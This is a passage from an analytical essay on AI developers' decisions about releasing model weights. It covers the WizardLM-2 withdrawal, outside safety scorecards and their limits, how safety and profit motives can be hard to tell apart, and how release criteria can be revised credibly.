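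Breaches of internal release rules rarely become public, but one did in April 2024. Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2, which they described as one of the most powerful open models, and Microsoft deleted it within hours. In an apology reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had not released a model for months, did not know the new process well and had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. According to a news report quoted on Slashdot, Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication and tested whether models would produce violent or disturbing content.

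By the time Microsoft deleted the model, several people had already downloaded it and posted copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The hosting company DeepInfra was still offering the smaller version in April 2026 (*microsoft/WizardLM-2-7B*, 2024).

This is a clearer breach than any in the table, because Microsoft already had a rule and the team admitted not following it. The breach was an oversight, and there is no evidence that the model was unusually dangerous. The public learned of the missed test because the team had to explain why a published model had disappeared. If the board had approved WizardLM-2 after a careless test, outsiders would probably never have heard about it.

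Microsoft's process relied on researchers to remember a step. Blocking the upload of weights until the board has signed off would be safer.

### What outside scorecards measure

The broadest recent attempt to measure how well AI companies manage risk is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

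| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety framework | Flagship weights in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | Private |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Private |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Private |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | Private |
| Z.AI | 0.88 | D- | Public |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | Private |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | Private |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Public |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Public |

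The three companies that published their flagship weights average 0.56, and the other six average 1.63. This gap doesn't show that publishing weights caused the low scores, because most of the indicators concern other things, such as whistleblowing, military contracts and support for regulation. Companies get credit on one indicator for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, so the index partly measures agreement with a policy position.

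Only one indicator directly covers the danger of released weights. It measures whether a company stops people from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, and an ordinary open-weight release scores badly on it. But the same release counts in a company's favour on the user privacy indicator, because people can run the model without sending anyone their data. Neither indicator covers whether the company had a criterion for its decision. The entry for xAI lists Grok 1 as the only released model, although xAI had published Grok 2 ten months earlier.

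The reviewers' finding about human uplift trials is more relevant to weights. No company had run trials like those Meta ran for Llama 3.1 on the flagship models in the index, so the most direct test of OpenAI's High level in biology was missing.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers only written policies. It scores twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria, many borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since nuclear engineers have had decades to develop theirs.

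Stelling and colleagues' detailed findings match the vague rows in the table of decisions. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without quantifying them. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as a pause, which doesn't commit them to taking it. The study assessed only what companies had written down, so the scores don't show whether a company followed its policy or how carefully it behaved.

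Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, came closer to measuring behaviour. Sixteen companies had made eight promises to the US government in 2023 and 2024. Wang and colleagues split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator that its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers scored each case separately and agreed 75.6% of the time before settling their differences. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

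The companies did worst on the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure fits their other results. Eleven companies scored zero and three scored 66.7%, so the average would be 16.7% if the remaining two each got one point out of three.

That number has little to do with open weights, because the promise was to protect unreleased weights from theft and insiders. Meta scored zero because Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of such protection. Meta may have had protection it didn't disclose, and a company can have good reason to keep its security measures secret. The score also doesn't show that Meta broke a promise by publishing Llama.

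A high score can also mislead. The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies without models that generate either passed automatically. Release conditions have the same weakness. A developer that promises to withhold any model able to build a nuclear weapon unaided will keep that promise for years without having to make a difficult decision.

### When safety and profit agree

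Even if a developer published a criterion early and followed it, that would not show why the developer adopted it. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier, has a dangerous model that earns a lot of money. If it would withhold the weights nine times out of ten whether its motive was caution or greed, then its decision to withhold them is not evidence for one motive over the other.

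The two motives come apart only for some kinds of model:

| Larkfield's model | If safety decides | If income from hosting decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and profitable | Withhold | Withhold |
| Dangerous but no longer profitable | Withhold | No reason to withhold |
| Harmless and profitable | No reason to withhold | Withhold |
| Harmless and no longer profitable | No reason to withhold | No reason to withhold |

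Meta sells access to Muse Wonder and planned to bring it first to subscribers of its Muse assistant, so the model is profitable or meant to be. Meta may also have found it dangerous. Either profit or safety would lead Meta to keep the weights private, and Wang's explanation, which Kitson reports as security and performance, doesn't distinguish between the two.

Motives are easier to infer from some older decisions. OpenAI sold no models in February 2019, so lost sales can't explain why it withheld GPT-2, though a wish for publicity might. Meta did not sell access to Llama 2 either, and it published a larger model on the day it held back the 34B ones, so its explanation that testing was unfinished is fairly believable. Danger can't explain why OpenAI kept the smallest GPT-3 model private, because it had already published a GPT-2 of about the same size. Neither danger nor lost sales explains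 the case of Grok 3 very well, but neglect might, or some legal worry that xAI has not mentioned.

The same problem arises when a developer that benefits commercially from open weights, such as Thinking Machines or Moonshot, releases a model. A favourable safety finding may be accurate, but the decision to publish is weak evidence that the company would have acted on an unfavourable one.

As a model ages, it usually earns less, and its marginal risk also falls because rivals publish similar models. If Meta publishes Muse Wonder in a year, it could attribute the decision to lower risk, while a sceptic could attribute it to lower sales. To choose between these explanations, an observer would need results from the same hostile fine-tuning test on Muse Wonder and on the best downloadable models, both now and at the time of release. If Muse Wonder still had a large lead over those models in biology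 when Meta published it, falling sales would be the better explanation. If the lead had disappeared months earlier but Meta waited until a successor was earning more, that would also suggest a financial motive.

A developer's decision is better evidence when it goes against the company's commercial interest. Publishing a profitable model because it passed a test would show that the company isn't using safety as an excuse to protect sales. Withholding an old, unprofitable model because it failed a test would show that the test affects the company's decisions. The table contains no clear example of either.

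### Should criteria change as evidence arrives?

Developers reply that fixed criteria would be foolish in a field that changes this fast. Meta wrote in its first framework that it expected to update the document as the technology and its own understanding of the risks developed. In its second framework, Meta said it did not commit to particular tests because evaluating AI models was a "nascent science".

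Developers can have good reason to change their criteria. If OpenAI had permanently withheld the weights of any model that could write believable news articles, its worry in 2019, it could never have published gpt-oss, and few people would have been safer. Tests also become less useful over time, for instance when the answers appear online and models memorise them. Criteria may also need to cover new dangers. Meta's first framework did not cover loss of control, and it was reasonable for Meta to add it later.

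But if evidence drives the changes, some of them should make release harder. Meta's 2026 revision fits this reasonably well, since it widened the rules, though it also softened some of the consequences. Promises to pause development, however, have only become weaker. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to stop unilaterally if a model approaches a danger threshold. Some of them now take account of what competitors do. A company can reasonably argue that pausing alone achieves little while its rivals continue, but that argument doesn't depend on new evidence about how dangerous the models are.

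A change can also be both justified and convenient. Suppose Larkfield has promised not to publish a model that solves more than 40% of 100 hacking tasks, and its new model solves 46. Larkfield then discovers that the answers to 12 of the tasks were online, and that the model solved all 12. Without them, the score is 34 of 88, or 38.6%, which is under the limit. Removing the leaked tasks is good practice, but a company that hopes to publish will look much harder for leaked answers after a score of 46 than after a score of 36.

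Larkfield could make the change believable by publishing both scores, having an outside tester confirm the leak, and removing the same tasks from its earlier models' scores. If possible, it should also check for leaked answers before testing the model. Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers record what changed in each version of a framework and why. This is simpler, and no developer has a good reason to refuse it. They point out that without such a record, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change strengthened or weakened the framework.

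The need to learn from evidence explains why a developer might change a rule, and perhaps why it would word the rule loosely. It doesn't explain missed dates or missing frameworks. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI kept its cut-off scores for gpt-oss private, since a company can revise a published number as easily as a secret one.
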